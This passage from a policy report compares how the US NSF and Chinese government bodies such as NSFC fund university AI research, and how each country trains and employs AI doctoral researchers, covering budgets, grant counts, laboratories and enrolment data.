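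In a report accompanying the 2026 budget law, Congress instructed NSF not to cut any directorate's funding by more than 5% from its 2024 level. Such instructions do not have the force of law, but agencies normally follow them. NSF has not explained why it did not follow this one.

Some of the money may be going to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion TIP programme for independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. NSF staff suspected this in June, according to van Deelen, but had no proof. X-Labs teams are to receive $10–50 million a year under contracts with technical milestones, much as DARPA's teams do. The $1.5 billion would pay for 2,500 ordinary grants of $600,000.

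Universities are likely to receive a smaller share of TIP's money than of the older directorates' money. About 80% of NSF's research and education money goes to colleges and universities, but in 2025 the law reserved 41% of TIP's budget for small businesses. University researchers can still join teams that TIP funds. Professors may find more support than before for building a working robot with a company, and less for studying why a training method works.

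### The budget for fiscal 2027

The administration has asked for another deep cut to NSF's budget. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) totals $4.86 billion, including $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker. The remaining $3.96 billion is less than half of the 2026 budget.

The administration's 2027 request would give AI $655 million, or 17% of NSF's proposed $3.96 billion budget. AI's share was 7% in 2024, and it would rise only because the administration wants to cut almost everything else. The amount for AI has barely changed, since NSF planned to spend about $636 million on it in 2024 and the administration requested the same $655 million for 2026. After inflation, the 2027 figure would probably be a small cut.

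Besides research on AI methods, the $655 million includes money for education, data collections, test sites and the use of AI in other sciences. The work in other sciences contributes to the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. NSF plans to fund automated laboratories and very large scientific datasets for training AI systems.

Congress rejected most of the administration's proposed cut for 2026 but has not yet settled the 2027 budget. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). On 7 December, negotiators still had not agreed on what should follow, although one congressman expected them to publish bills that day (Cohen, 2026, *BGOV Budget*). A generous budget would not guarantee more grants, as 2026 has shown.

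### Arguments about what NSF should fund

In July 2026, the White House published *Science: A New Golden Age*, which argues for funding promising individuals and using AI to speed up discovery. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026), by NSF's acting head, Brian Stone, explains how the agency would put these ideas into practice. Outstanding researchers will be able to request grants of five years or longer, so they can work on hard questions without needing quick results. For untested ideas, NSF will offer small, short grants with applications of only a few pages.

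Stone also wants to change how NSF chooses projects. Review panels tend to look for agreement, so a risky proposal that divides experts may lose to a safer one that nobody minds. NSF plans to try "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that the panel might reject. NSF presents this as an experiment. It is not yet clear whether golden tickets help NSF choose better research, and a reviewer could use one for a friend's weak proposal.

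Longer grants leave money for fewer new ones each year. If the imaginary $300 million programme gave each project $200,000 a year for five years instead of three, each grant would cost $1 million, and the programme could start only 300 a year instead of 500. The number of new grants would fall by 40%, but the programme would still support 1,500 projects at any time, so no research would be lost. This supports NSF's point that grant counts can mislead. However, a new professor would have a much lower chance of winning a grant in any one year.

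NSF's preference for larger grants doesn't fully explain the 2026 figures, either. In physics, the number of grants fell by only 13%, but the money fell by more, so the average grant became smaller. NSF as a whole also committed less money, which longer grants alone would not cause.

Robert Atkinson, the founder of the think tank ITIF, has a more fundamental objection, which is that too much of the choice of research is left to individual scientists and their curiosity. He thinks the United States is in an industrial contest with China and should direct more of its research towards the industries that matter in it. Basic research results are open to everyone, so a foreign company with good engineers and factories may profit from them as much as a US company does.

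The Michigan example partly supports Atkinson, since engineers in Hangzhou could use the published method for free. But they could also do so if a Washington official had chosen the topic, as long as the professor published the results. Directing research towards US industry keeps the benefits in the US only if the results stay secret for a time, or if US companies are better placed to use them. Officials would also have to guess which topics will matter, and even DARPA's managers, whose job is to make such guesses, back several competing teams.

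Universities defend investigator-led research by pointing to its past successes. Agarwal credits NSF-funded research with advances behind the internet, AI, magnetic resonance imaging and gene editing. NSF makes a similar claim about AI in its budget request. These examples show that some very valuable work began without a clear product in mind, so funding only work with an obvious use would risk excluding such research. But they don't establish how often investigator-led research fails, or whether companies would have made the same discoveries a few years later.

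The universities' most urgent complaint is the lack of grants, whatever their type. When a grant is late, a university can often pay staff from its own reserves for a while. Many AAU members report that these reserves are running out, and some have cut staff and doctoral places. NSF told one researcher that it would fund two proposals in spring 2025, but the money never came. The researcher had to let go a senior postdoctoral researcher and a full-time assistant, and could no longer train the usual 10–12 undergraduates.

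Joshua Rosenbloom, an economist at Iowa State University, told Zhang that uncertainty makes such losses worse. A university that expects the money to return next year has good reason to spend its savings to keep a research group together. If it cannot tell whether the cuts are temporary, it is more likely to keep the savings and let the group go.

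## How Chinese government money reaches university AI researchers

Chinese universities get government money for AI research in several ways. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) awards grants for individual projects. The science ministry's programmes pay teams to work on problems that officials have chosen, and national key laboratories receive regular funding for a long-term mission. Selected universities also get block funding under a scheme called Double First-Class. Provinces and cities add their own money, and some have founded large AI laboratories that share staff and students with universities.

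| Channel | Who chooses the topic | Who competes | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC's ordinary grants | The researcher | Individual researchers | 3–4 years |
| NSFC's programmes on set topics | NSFC, advised by scientists | Research teams | 3–5 years |
| Science ministry programmes | Officials and their expert advisers | Teams from several institutions | 3–5 years |
| National key laboratories | The laboratory, within an approved mission | Institutions that want to host one | Open-ended, with periodic reviews |
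| Double First-Class | The university, within selected subjects | Universities | About 5 years |
| Provincial and city grants | The researcher or the local government | Local researchers | 2–3 years |

### NSFC's ordinary grants

NSFC's 2026 budget, *2026 年度部门预算* (2026), allocates 41.86 billion yuan to its science fund, 6.1% more than in 2025. That is about $6 billion at the market exchange rate and $12 billion at PPP, compared with NSF's $8.75 billion. The two agencies do not cover the same fields. Medicine received 23% of the money in NSFC's largest programme in 2025, while in the United States a separate agency, the National Institutes of Health, funds most medical research.

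NSFC's largest programme is the General Program, in which researchers choose their own topics and usually receive four years of funding. The current rules are in *国家自然科学基金面上项目管理办法* (2026). Applicants need experience of basic research and either a doctorate, a senior post or recommendations from two senior colleagues. They may apply only once a year.

A professor in Hangzhou who wanted to study the same memory problem as the Michigan professor would read NSFC's guide in January and apply by 20 March. NSFC would send the proposal to at least three specialists, chosen at random from its database of reviewers. A panel would then vote by secret ballot on the proposals that did well, and each would need more than half of the votes. NSFC decides in August, about five months after the deadline, while NSF can take more than a year.

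The Hangzhou professor would get about 500,000 yuan for direct costs, or 125,000 yuan a year. Even at PPP, that is only $36,000, about a quarter of the Michigan project's annual direct costs. This is partly because the university, rather than the grant, pays a Chinese professor's salary. But NSFC also divides its money among more projects. It made 58,777 awards in 2025, almost seven times as many as NSF.

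Early-career researchers can apply for a smaller grant from the Young Scientists Fund (Category C). In a survey for NSFC's annual accounts, *2025 年度部门决算* (2026), 89% of the fund's grant holders said their grant was for the first national project they had led. The accounts also give success rates for the Information Sciences department, which funds AI along with subjects such as electronics and communications.

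| Information Sciences, 2025 | Applications | Grants | Success rate | Usual grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Program | 21,284 | 2,476 | 11.6% | 500,000 yuan over 4 years |
| Young Scientists Fund (C) | 16,043 | 2,814 | 17.5% | 300,000 yuan over 3 years |

These grants totalled 2.08 billion yuan, so the department gave AI research at most that much through the two programmes. If all applicants to the General Program had an equal chance, winning a grant would take eight or nine attempts on average.

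The department's success rate in the Young Scientists Fund was still 23.1% in 2023. The rate fell because applications grew much faster than grants. Applications grew because China is producing more PhDs and more researchers are returning from abroad. Outside evaluators hired by NSFC also blamed universities that set application targets and reward or punish staff accordingly. Some teachers and hospital doctors feel obliged to apply even though research is not their main job.

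NSFC responded in August 2026 by announcing over 69,560 awards, 31% more than in the same round a year earlier, according to Jin's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects*. The number of General Program grants rose by 15% and the number of Category C grants by 50%. Both grew faster than applications, so success rates must have improved.

It is less clear how NSFC will pay for them. At 2025 grant sizes, the extra awards in these two programmes would cost about 5.3 billion yuan over their lifetimes, but the science fund's annual budget grew by only 2.4 billion. NSFC may have made the grants smaller, as its evaluators had suggested, or left much of the cost to later budgets. Leaving the cost to later budgets would allow more grants now but reduce the money for new ones in 2027 and 2028, the reverse of NSF's switch to paying in full.

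### When NSFC sets the topic

NSFC also runs programmes on topics it chooses. One of them seeks AI methods that people can understand and that work across many tasks. Its call for proposals, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), sets numerical targets for its topics. One team must explain why language models improve predictably as they grow, and test its findings on models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network). The team must also design a new type of network, train it on at least 30 billion tokens (pieces of words), and show that it beats a standard transformer.

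The team would get 3–5 million yuan over three years for this. NSFC planned about four projects of this size and five smaller ones at 2 million yuan each. A year earlier, it had planned larger grants of 8–12 million yuan over four years, plus 15 exploratory projects at 400,000 yuan each, according to NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025). The planned total for new projects fell from 48–60 million yuan to 22–30 million. This is only one programme, so the fall does not mean that NSFC is spending less on AI overall.

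Scientists help choose some of these topics. According to NSFC's *关于征集2027年度信息科学领域重大项目立项建议的通告* (2026), groups of up to three researchers, led by someone of full professor rank, propose subjects for major projects in Information Sciences, and a committee of experts then votes on them. A young researcher with an unusual idea has less influence in these projects than in the General Program.

NSFC's Department of Information Sciences funds "non-consensus" projects for ideas that divide experts. These projects have much the same purpose as NSF's golden tickets. They receive 1–10 million yuan, generally for up to five years, according to the department's *国家自然科学基金委员会信息科学部关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告* (2026). Funding grows in stages, and researchers close to a breakthrough can ask for an extension.

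About half of NSFC's money still goes to topics that researchers choose themselves. *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding* (Li, 2026) reports that NSFC awarded 37.07 billion yuan in 2025, including 18.6 billion through the General Program and Category C grants.

### Ministry programmes and key laboratories

The National Key R&D Programme, which the government created in 2016 by merging older schemes, limits researchers' choice of topic. Officials and expert advisers list problems for each field, often with performance targets, and teams from universities, institutes and companies compete for funding to work on them. AI also has its own national project, part of a group of large science projects that run to 2030.

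In 2023, the government moved the day-to-day management of major science and technology projects from the science ministry to specialised agencies. NSFC now manages some of the basic research in these projects, so its total government funding can move in the opposite direction from its science fund. The total falls by 14.9% in 2026, to 51.2 billion yuan, because it includes less money for the projects. Subtracting the other budget items leaves about 14.1 billion yuan for them in 2025 and 3.5 billion in 2026.

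The five-year planning cycle probably explains much of the drop. The finance ministry said central spending on applied research was falling because 2025 was the last year of the old plan and some projects under the new one were not yet final. A university group that depends on such projects may therefore have less funding for a year between plans.

National key laboratories offer steadier support. Most belong to universities or research institutes, and some to companies. Institutions compete to host them, and each laboratory's leaders then choose projects within its approved mission. Nanjing University, for example, has a key laboratory for software technology with a well-known machine-learning group. The government began reorganising the system in 2022, so even long-established laboratories had to justify their place.

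### Double First-Class and local money

Under Double First-Class, the central government selects universities and the subjects that each should raise to world standard. The 2022 list includes 147 of China's roughly 3,000 higher-education institutions. Each university decides how to spend the money within the scheme's rules, and might hire AI professors, buy equipment or open a new school. A professor who wants a share has to persuade the university's leaders rather than outside reviewers.

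Provincial grants are often small. In 2025, Guangdong planned to divide 400 million yuan among 3,101 projects, according to the province's list of proposed awards. The totals fit 3,001 ordinary grants of 100,000 yuan and 100 grants of a million yuan for outstanding young researchers. That makes an ordinary grant a fifth the size of one from NSFC's General Program. In most subjects, Guangdong also limits how many proposals an institution may submit for ordinary grants. The 2026 limit starts from the number of awards the institution won in the previous three years, plus five, so institutions that won more can submit more proposals.

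The city-level Beijing Natural Science Foundation runs joint funds with set topics. Its 2026 guide, *2026年度北京市自然科学基金联合基金项目（储备）指南*, includes a topic on running multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, more efficiently in offices. Some projects in the foundation's second guide of the year receive 300,000 yuan for two years. Such grants suit a professor who already works on a local company's problem better than one with a theoretical question.

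### AI laboratories outside the universities

Local governments have also funded new-type research institutes, which operate outside the ordinary university structure and often have ties to companies. These institutes can hire engineers on more flexible terms than universities can and assign them to a single large model, a project too expensive for a four-year grant of 500,000 yuan.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in November 2018 with support from the city government and the science ministry. Its founders included Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and companies such as Baidu and Xiaomi. BAAI funds selected professors, who keep their university posts. In 2021, it released Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, only some of which were active for any one input. It has since published the BGE models, which help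 search systems find passages with similar meanings, and software for training models on chips from different makers.

Shanghai's government set up the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2020. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, was a professor in Hong Kong and a founder of the AI company SenseTime. The laboratory works with universities including Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan, and doctoral students can enrol at a partner university and do their research at the laboratory. Its main products are the InternLM language models, the InternVL models for images and text, and OpenCompass, a set of tools for comparing models.

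Peng Cheng Laboratory, founded in Shenzhen in 2018 with provincial and city money, focuses on networks and large computing systems. Its first director was Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University. The laboratory gives professors joint appointments and trains doctoral students together with universities. In 2021, it helped Huawei develop PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters. It later built its own model of that size, Peng Cheng Mind.

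In all of these laboratories, directors and their government backers influence the research more than outside reviewers do. A university researcher who joins gets access to engineers and chips but has to work on something that fits the laboratory's plans.

### What the 2026–2030 plan promises

In October 2025, the Communist Party's leadership published its recommendations for the new five-year plan. It wanted a larger share of R&D spending to go to basic research, with more long-term, stable support. For AI, it called for advances in basic theory and core technology, and for a nationwide "AI Plus" campaign to spread AI through the economy. The campaign is mostly about using AI, although it includes scientific research.

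The first budget under the plan gives basic research a large increase. Central government spending on science and technology is to rise by 10% in 2026, to 426.4 billion yuan, according to *China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year* (Chen, 2026). Of this, 116.9 billion yuan is for basic research. The finance ministry attributed the increase mainly to laboratory funding and central investment.

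| Central budget for basic research, 2026 | Amount | Increase on 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NSFC's science fund | 41.9 billion yuan | 2.4 billion yuan |
| Special basic research projects | 22.8 billion yuan | 7.0 billion yuan |
| Other basic research | 20.5 billion yuan | 6.9 billion yuan |
| All basic research, including items not listed | 116.9 billion yuan | 16.4 billion yuan |

NSFC's science fund receives only about 15% of the increase, so most of the new money, if it reaches universities at all, will come through laboratories and special projects rather than the grants that individual professors compete for. The budget lines do not show how much is for AI.

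### Does central direction help?

Supporters of central direction argue that it lets a government concentrate money and people on a few important technologies. CSIS adds that the government's choices show universities and companies where to focus their own efforts, and that long commitments help technologies that have no market yet, such as quantum computing. In 2023, Chinese government laboratories and institutes spent over one and a half times as much on R&D as their US counterparts.

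AI is a weak example for this argument because, as CSIS acknowledges, private companies made the most important advances in frontier AI in both China and the United States. DeepSeek, whose models brought Chinese AI worldwide attention in early 2025, is a private company. Government support may still have helped such companies by training their staff and paying for earlier research, but that is different from officials choosing the right project.

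The strongest recent evidence in China's favour is that NSFC made far more grants in 2026, while NSF made far fewer. However, most of the additional NSFC grants went to researchers who had chosen their own topics. China's advantages in 2026 were a growing budget and timely funding decisions, neither of which requires a country to direct its scientists.

Chinese funding is also shorter-term than its reputation suggests. Most NSFC grants last three or four years, much like NSF's, and the AI methods programme has cut its longest grants from four years to three. In 2025, NSFC spent only 58% of one 3.4-billion-yuan budget line for basic research because some approvals and mid-term checks were late. From 2026, however, a few researchers can get long-term support through a separate competition for men under 35 and women under 38 who apply for the Young Scientists Fund's top category, according to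 *2026 年国家自然科学基金项目申请新政策新要求* (2026).

Critics often point out that only a small share of China's R&D money goes to basic research. This is mostly because of company spending. In the central government's science and technology budget for 2026, basic research makes up 27%, slightly more than its share of US federal R&D funding, although the two budgets do not cover quite the same things.

Funding is concentrated in a few places. Beijing, Jiangsu, Guangdong, Shanghai and Zhejiang won 49% of Category C grants in 2025, though they have less than a quarter of China's population. Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Qinghai and Tibet together won 1.1%, with nearly 5% of the population. Strong universities attract strong applicants, so some of this gap would exist even if the competition were fair. NSFC has a separate programme for less developed regions, but NSFC's evaluators warned that weaker regions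 would struggle to keep young scientists.

Local governments also duplicate each other's work. BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory all built large language models within a few years, each with its own staff and chips. Some duplication is useful, as in DARPA's competitions between teams. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025) concluded from interviews with experts that competition between regional clusters for talent and capital had helped Chinese AI to advance. But unlike DARPA, which can drop a losing team, a city has good reasons to keep its own laboratory open even if another city's is better.

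### Paper counts and the reform of research evaluation

For years, many Chinese universities paid researchers bonuses for papers in journals listed in the Science Citation Index (SCI), a US-made database, and counted such papers when deciding on promotions. This favoured quick projects with several publishable results over difficult questions that might yield nothing for years. In 2020, the education and science ministries told universities to stop paying for papers and relying on SCI counts. Reviewers were to read a few of each researcher's best works instead.

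NSFC now uses this method. In 2025, it also renamed its grants for young scientists as categories A, B and C, because universities had been treating the old names as titles that qualified holders for better jobs and pay. But NSFC still counts output. In its accounts, it reports that the General Program projects completed in 2025 produced 228,482 SCI papers, an average of 11.8 per project, and gives totals for patents, prizes and graduates.

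According to the accounts, NSFC aimed for at least 10 "original research results" in 2025, measured by national science prizes, and got 134. It took a point off its own score for setting the target too low, and raised the target to 50 for 2026.

Chinese scientists have also long complained about personal connections. In a 2010 editorial in *Science*, the biologists Shi Yigong and Rao Yi wrote that merit might still decide small NSFC grants, but that good relations with officials mattered more for the largest projects. They argued that some calls for proposals were so narrow that everyone could tell who was supposed to win. NSFC is still trying to stop people from lobbying reviewers, and listed this among seven reforms for 2026, according to Huanqiu's *推出7项改革!2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南出炉*. In the 2025 survey, applicants to Category C rated the fairness of its reviews at 3.85 out of 5.

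Many researchers are slow to spend their grant money. General Program projects that ended in 2025 had used 76% of their budgets on average. Category C grants come as a lump sum without a detailed budget, but some young researchers hesitate to use this freedom because they are afraid of breaking a rule. NSFC's evaluators found that universities, which often base promotions on grants, care much more about winning them than about what the projects achieve. The evaluators suggested grading completed projects and considering the grades when the researchers apply again. That would make results matter more, but it would also give researchers another score to try to raise.

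## How each country trains AI researchers

In both countries, future AI researchers usually take a first degree in computer science or a related subject and then a doctorate. US departments decide how many doctoral students to admit, largely based on how many they can pay. In China, the government sets a yearly quota for each university. US computing departments enrolled fewer new doctoral students in 2025, while Chinese universities admitted 201,600 across all subjects, more than twice as many as in 2017.

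### Counting AI degrees

Very few US students graduate with a degree called artificial intelligence, because most universities record their AI graduates under computer science. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* therefore uses two wider groups of subjects drawn up by the White House. "AI software" includes computer programming and applied mathematics as well as AI itself, and "AI hardware" includes electrical engineering and some physics. In 2024, US universities awarded about 121,000 bachelor's and 95,000 master's degrees in the software group, and 96,000 bachelor's and 43,000 master's degrees in the hardware group, though most of these graduates will never do AI research.

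Counts of doctorates vary just as much with the definition. The official US figure comes from NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) gives a higher number because it adds fields such as computer engineering. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* has the most recent data but covers only the US and Canadian departments that answered. For China, the education ministry's bulletin, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), gives a total for all subjects but no separate figure for computer science.

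| Source and year | New doctorates | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| NCSES, 2024 | 2,595 | US research doctorates in computer and information science |
| National Academies, 2023 | Over 3,900 | US computing, including computer engineering and computational science |
| Computing Research Association, 2025 | 2,198 | Computing departments in the US and Canada that answered |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | 6,030 | US "AI software" subjects |
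| Stanford HAI, 2024 | 9,550 | US "AI hardware" subjects |
| Chinese education ministry, 2025 | 112,900 | All subjects |

US universities awarded 58,131 research doctorates in all subjects in 2024, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. China now awards almost twice as many doctorates. Axios' *The shrinking future of Ph.D.s* (2025) wrongly put the United States first. The totals are not quite comparable because China's includes professional doctorates in subjects such as clinical medicine, while the US total excludes medical degrees.

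Computing accounted for 4.5% of US doctorates. The same share in China would mean about 5,000 computing doctorates a year, but this is only a rough guide because China's mix of subjects is different. Stanford HAI ranks the United States first in computing and communications graduates at every level, but the OECD data it uses leave out China and India.

### The route to a US doctorate

US students can apply for a doctorate straight after a bachelor's degree. They take courses, pass a qualifying exam and then spend several years researching a thesis. Those who finished a computing doctorate in 2024 had spent a median of 5.7 years in the programme, and their median age was almost 31. About 73% had a master's degree. Only 38% had a first degree in computing, so many must have come from subjects such as mathematics and engineering.

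The number of undergraduates majoring in computer science at four-year universities fell by 11% between 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI links the fall to a weaker market for junior programmers, as AI takes over some of their tasks. The fall need not reduce the number of researchers, because most computing undergraduates never intended to take a doctorate. The National Academies, which advise the US government, found that doctoral programmes had plenty of qualified applicants and would admit more if they had the money and professors to train them.

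### Who pays US doctoral students

A US doctoral student in computing usually lives on a fellowship, a teaching post or a research assistant's pay from a grant. Fellows can choose their projects more freely than research assistants. Teaching assistants mark work and run classes, and the department pays them from its own budget. Many students move between these sources of income during their degree. The doctoral student in Michigan, for example, is paid from a three-year grant but will probably need almost six years to finish, so the professor must win another grant or the department must find the student a teaching post.

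A fall in funding affects new students first. Suppose a department can pay 100 doctoral students for five years each, so 20 graduate and 20 start every year. If its funding falls by 10%, it can pay only 90. It has already promised to support the 80 who are partway through, so it has room for only 10 new students, half the usual number.

Departments may cut PhD places before they lose any money, because they have to guess how much they will have in five years. Some universities now let departments admit only students whose funding is already secure, according to Miller and Smith's *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*. When agencies ended grants early, some students had to start new projects. Universities often paid for their extra time, which left less money for new students. Miller and Smith work for the Association of American Universities,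 which lobbies for research funding, so they have an interest in stressing the harm.

In the 63 departments that answered the Computing Research Association's survey every year, the number of new doctoral students in computer science fell by 15% in 2025, to 1,446. A shortage of applicants can't explain the fall, because foreign applications to these departments rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025 and domestic ones by 44%. Some foreign students, however, may have been admitted but failed to get a visa. Compared with a year earlier, the departments also had 6.6% fewer assistant professors and 5.4% fewer full professors to supervise students.

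Teaching posts may not make up for lost grants. Master's students usually pay tuition, which departments can use to employ doctoral students as teachers. But total enrolment in computing master's programmes fell by 25% in 2025 among departments that reported both years.

### Cuts in 2026 and their delayed effect

For autumn 2026, 55 leading research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants across all subjects than a year earlier. Foreign applications fell by 21%, according to Miller and Smith, while domestic applications rose by 3%. The universities also cut places for domestic students, so the fall in foreign applications was only part of the cause.

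Universities differed greatly in how much they cut. Axios reported that Harvard planned to reduce doctoral places in the sciences by 75%. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Graduate School will limit enrollment* reports that Yale chose to cut science and engineering enrolment by 5%, although some programmes could cut more if they expected to lose grants. Yale also faced a new tax on its endowment income and expected its cuts to be permanent. Katy Smith's *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent* describes how the University of Arizona kept its admissions steady by spending more of its own money. None of these figures is for AI alone, and a university may protect computing while cutting other subjects.

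Departments that reported both years awarded 14% more computing doctorates in 2025 than in 2024, because large groups of students who started in the early 2020s were finishing. But the Computing Research Association expects the recent cuts to reduce the number of graduates in the early 2030s. The cuts will affect university research sooner, since doctoral students do much of it.

### The swing in NSF fellowships

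NSF awarded 1,000 Graduate Research Fellowships in April 2025, half the usual number. A few months later it added 500, mostly in areas the administration favoured, such as AI and quantum science, bringing the year's total to 1,500. In April 2026, it awarded a record 2,599, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*. Almost 14,000 people had applied, so about 19% succeeded.

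NSF awarded 1,099 more fellowships in 2026 than the year before. About 15 of the extra fellowships were in AI or machine learning, compared with 508 in engineering. NSF listed 103 fellowships under AI or machine learning in 2026, up 17%, but their share of the total fell from about 6% to 4%. Some fellows in robotics or other fields may also work on AI, so the category probably undercounts AI researchers.

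In 2026 NSF also limited applications to undergraduates and first-year graduate students. Second-year graduate students had been eligible for decades. The change favours people who knew early that they wanted to do research. The fellowships protect students for three years if their professor loses a grant, but only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents can hold them, which excludes most students in computing doctoral programmes.

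### How far US programmes depend on foreign students

Students on temporary visas earned 58% of US computing doctorates in 2024. Among graduates who reported their citizenship, the share was 61%, compared with 38% for science and engineering as a whole. NCSES's *Nearly Half of 2023 U.S. Doctorate Recipients with Temporary Visas* (2025) found that almost half of the visa holders across all subjects came from China or India. In computer science, 37% of the visa holders who earned doctorates between 2001 and 2020 came from China, according to the National Academies.

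The United States has long relied on foreign students. ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand* (2025) cites White House economists who found that non-citizens had earned over half of AI-related doctorates since 2003. Stanford HAI put the foreign share of "AI software" master's degrees at 67% in 2024.

Foreign students hold most of the places because they submit far more applications, not because departments prefer them. In the 2025 survey, departments received more than three times as many foreign applications as domestic ones, and made offers to about 12% of the foreign applications and 16% of the domestic ones. There were 10,817 domestic applications for roughly 3,100 places, but they came from fewer people, because most people apply to several universities. Without foreign students, departments would probably have to accept many domestic applicants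 whom they now reject, or leave places empty.

### AI majors and selective classes in China

In 2025, 13.35 million people sat China's national university entrance exam, according to the state-run Global Times. Students usually choose their subject when they apply after the exam, and they can often choose AI. In 2019, the education ministry approved the first 35 universities to offer an undergraduate AI major. By 2021, it had approved 345, and the number has since passed 500.

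Universities cannot train professors that quickly, so most of the new programmes must have relied on existing staff from computer science, automation and similar departments. Some AI degrees may therefore differ little from computer science degrees at the same universities. The number of AI majors is a poor way to compare China with the United States, where a student can spend most of a computer science degree on machine learning.

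Chinese universities have also set up schools of AI. A 2018 education ministry plan called for 50 AI schools, institutes or joint research centres by 2020. Nanjing University opened its school in 2018 under the machine-learning researcher Zhou Zhihua, and Tsinghua University opened a College of AI in 2024. The government is now testing national-level colleges in AI, integrated circuits and life sciences, which are meant to combine teaching with research and work in industry.

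The best-known selective programme, Tsinghua's Yao Class, is much older. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, started it for undergraduates in 2005. It takes only a few dozen students a year, many of them medallists in science olympiads. They study a great deal of mathematics and theory, and do research before they graduate. Former students include Danqi Chen, a language-model researcher at Princeton, and the founders of the Chinese AI company Megvii. Tsinghua added a similar class for AI in 2019.

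These results don't show how much the teaching contributes, because students who win olympiad medals would probably do well elsewhere too. Such classes are also far too small to be typical of computer science education in China, where universities award over five million bachelor's degrees a year.

### Doctoral quotas and engineering doctorates

Chinese students often take a master's degree before a doctorate, though strong ones can go directly from a bachelor's degree. Government quotas have allowed doctoral programmes to grow quickly. In 2020, three ministries told Double First-Class universities to train more postgraduates in AI and promised extra places. Across all subjects, Chinese universities had 753,600 doctoral students in 2025. They admitted 79% more doctoral students than graduated that year, so the number of new doctorates should keep rising for several years even if admissions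 stop growing.

Doctoral students in China receive a basic stipend from the state, which the government raised to 15,000 yuan a year at centrally run universities in 2017. That is about $4,300 adjusted for purchasing power, compared with $37,000 for an NSF fellow. Scholarships and payments from supervisors add to it, sometimes by a lot. Students are therefore less likely than those in the United States to lose their place when a professor fails to win a grant. Grants still matter, because many universities let professors take doctoral students only if they have research money.

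China has also made engineering doctorates more practical. Since January 2025, a law has allowed candidates for professional doctorates to defend a practical achievement, such as a new machine or process, instead of a traditional thesis. They must still explain the work in writing and answer examiners' questions. Wei Lianfeng, an engineer in the nuclear industry, earned one of the first such degrees at Harbin Institute of Technology in 2025 for work on vacuum laser welding.

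An AI engineer could in principle qualify for a degree with a system for training models on thousands of chips, which is valuable to a company but hard to turn into a conventional thesis. Examiners can check a thesis against the published literature, but such a system is harder to judge because the company may want to keep the details secret and a large team may have built it.

### Quality and graduate unemployment

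The best direct comparison of students' skills is *Computer science skills across China, India, Russia, and the United States* (2019), for which Prashant Loyalka and colleagues gave final-year undergraduates in the four countries the same two-hour exam. US students scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than Chinese students, which would put the average US student ahead of nearly 80% of the Chinese students. Students at elite Chinese universities did about as well as the average US student. The students took the exam before the first AI majors opened, so the results don't show whether the new programmes are any better.

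China's doctoral education may compare more favourably. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (2021), by Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at Georgetown University, found that much of the growth in Chinese science and engineering doctorates came from highly rated universities. But a university's reputation is a poor guide to how much attention each student gets, and supervisors may have less time as student numbers grow.

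Many Chinese graduates struggle to find work. About 12.2 million people, including postgraduates, completed a university or college course in 2025. That August, when most of them had just left, the official unemployment rate was 18.9% among 16–24-year-olds who were not studying and 7.2% among 25–29-year-olds, who include many new master's and doctoral graduates. Both figures include people who never went to university, and neither is specific to AI. Some of the growth in postgraduate numbers may come from people staying in education because jobs are scarce, rather than because they are interested in research.

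### Where new AI doctorates go

In North America, the share of new AI PhD graduates going into industry rose for a decade and then fell. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) quotes the figures for 2011 and 2022 from earlier editions of the AI Index, and the 2026 edition of the Index adds the figure for 2024.

| New AI doctorates, US and Canada | Industry | Academia |
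|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| 2022 | 70.7% | 20.0% |
| 2024 | 62.8% | 31.6% |

Stanford HAI reports a fall from 77% to 65%, leaving out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in the "other" category. If they are included, as they were in earlier editions, the fall is from 71% to 63%. Both calculations are correct, but comparing the 71% with the 65% would understate the drop.

Companies hired 280 of these graduates in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. Some of the academic jobs were probably temporary, since the survey counts postdoctoral posts as academic. NCSES found that the share of new computing doctorates taking postdoctoral posts rose by six percentage points between 2023 and 2024. Graduates in these posts may well join companies a year or two later, so the figures are weak evidence that AI's "brain drain" from universities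 has ended.

Newer data suggest that the shift has partly reversed. Among new US doctorates in all areas of computing, industry's share fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. Less than 1% of the 2025 graduates with known outcomes were unemployed, but departments did not know what had happened to more than a quarter of that year's graduates.

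A comparable share for China is hard to calculate. Chinese universities publish yearly reports on their graduates' jobs, but they group employers differently and rarely separate AI doctorates from other doctorates. Students on professional engineering doctorates complicate the count, because many already work for a company when they enrol.

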